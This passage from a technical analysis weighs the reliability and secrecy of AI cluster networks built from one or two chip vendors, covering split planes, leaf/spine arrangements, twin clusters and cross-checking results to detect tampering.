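A buyer who combines Broadcom switches with Nvidia NICs has two vendors but no backup, because each message needs both vendors' chips and traffic stops if either vendor's fail. The risk of losing service is therefore 10.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent for an all-Nvidia network. This comparison somewhat overstates the mixed network's disadvantage, because it treats all of Nvidia's chips as one risk. Nvidia's switch and NIC are separate designs, and an attacker might compromise only one of them, so the all-Nvidia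 figure should be somewhere between 6.0 and 10.7 per cent.

The case for the mixed network is stronger when the NICs encrypt the traffic, because the switches can then see each packet's destination and size but not its contents. An attacker inside the switch company would need help from someone at the NIC company to read the data, whereas in an all-Nvidia network both chips come from one company. Amazon says its Elastic Fabric Adapter encrypts traffic end to end, so its customers don't have to trust the switch vendor with their data, though they still have to trust Amazon's NICs.

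An operator can get a real backup within one cluster by giving each vendor its own planes. In an eight-plane network, for example, Nvidia could supply the switches for four planes and Broadcom for the other four. Araujo and colleagues tested a small version of losing one vendor's switches by disabling four of the eight links on one ConnectX-8. The NIC settled at about half its normal bandwidth and recovered once the links came back. A whole cluster that lost one vendor's switches would probably keep running at about half speed, but they didn't test a failure that large.

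The operator would have to turn off the bad vendor's planes completely. MRC sends an equal share of traffic over every plane still in use, so a few badly damaged planes could slow the rest. Separate planes also don't protect against a faulty NIC, because each NIC connects to all of them.

Splitting the planes between two vendors is worse for secrecy. MRC spreads each transfer across every plane, so each vendor's switches carry part of nearly every message. Without encryption, a compromised switch from either vendor could read some of that data.

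An operator could instead use one vendor for the leaves and the other for the spines. This gives the least protection, because traffic between distant servers needs both layers. A flaw in the spine vendor's design could stop all the spine switches together, leaving none to carry that traffic. The failure of a single switch is much less serious. When one spine switch stopped forwarding packets during a 75,000-GPU training job, the job dropped about 580,000 packets and slowed briefly, then ran at close to full speed while the switch was out of service.

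Two complete clusters, each with its own vendor for both switches and NICs, give the strongest separation. The operator can move urgent work from one to the other, and data that stays in one cluster is exposed only to that vendor's risk, which is 6.0 per cent in the illustration. This arrangement is less flexible, because a job too large for either cluster has to run across both.

An operator with two clusters can also look for tampering that changes results by running a sample of jobs on both vendors' networks and comparing the answers. Jouppi and colleagues list strict repeatability among the requirements for Google's TPU systems, because a job that gives a different answer the second time reveals a fault. Small differences between the two answers might be harmless, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A large difference would show that something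 was wrong, and a third run on other equipment could help show which network was at fault.
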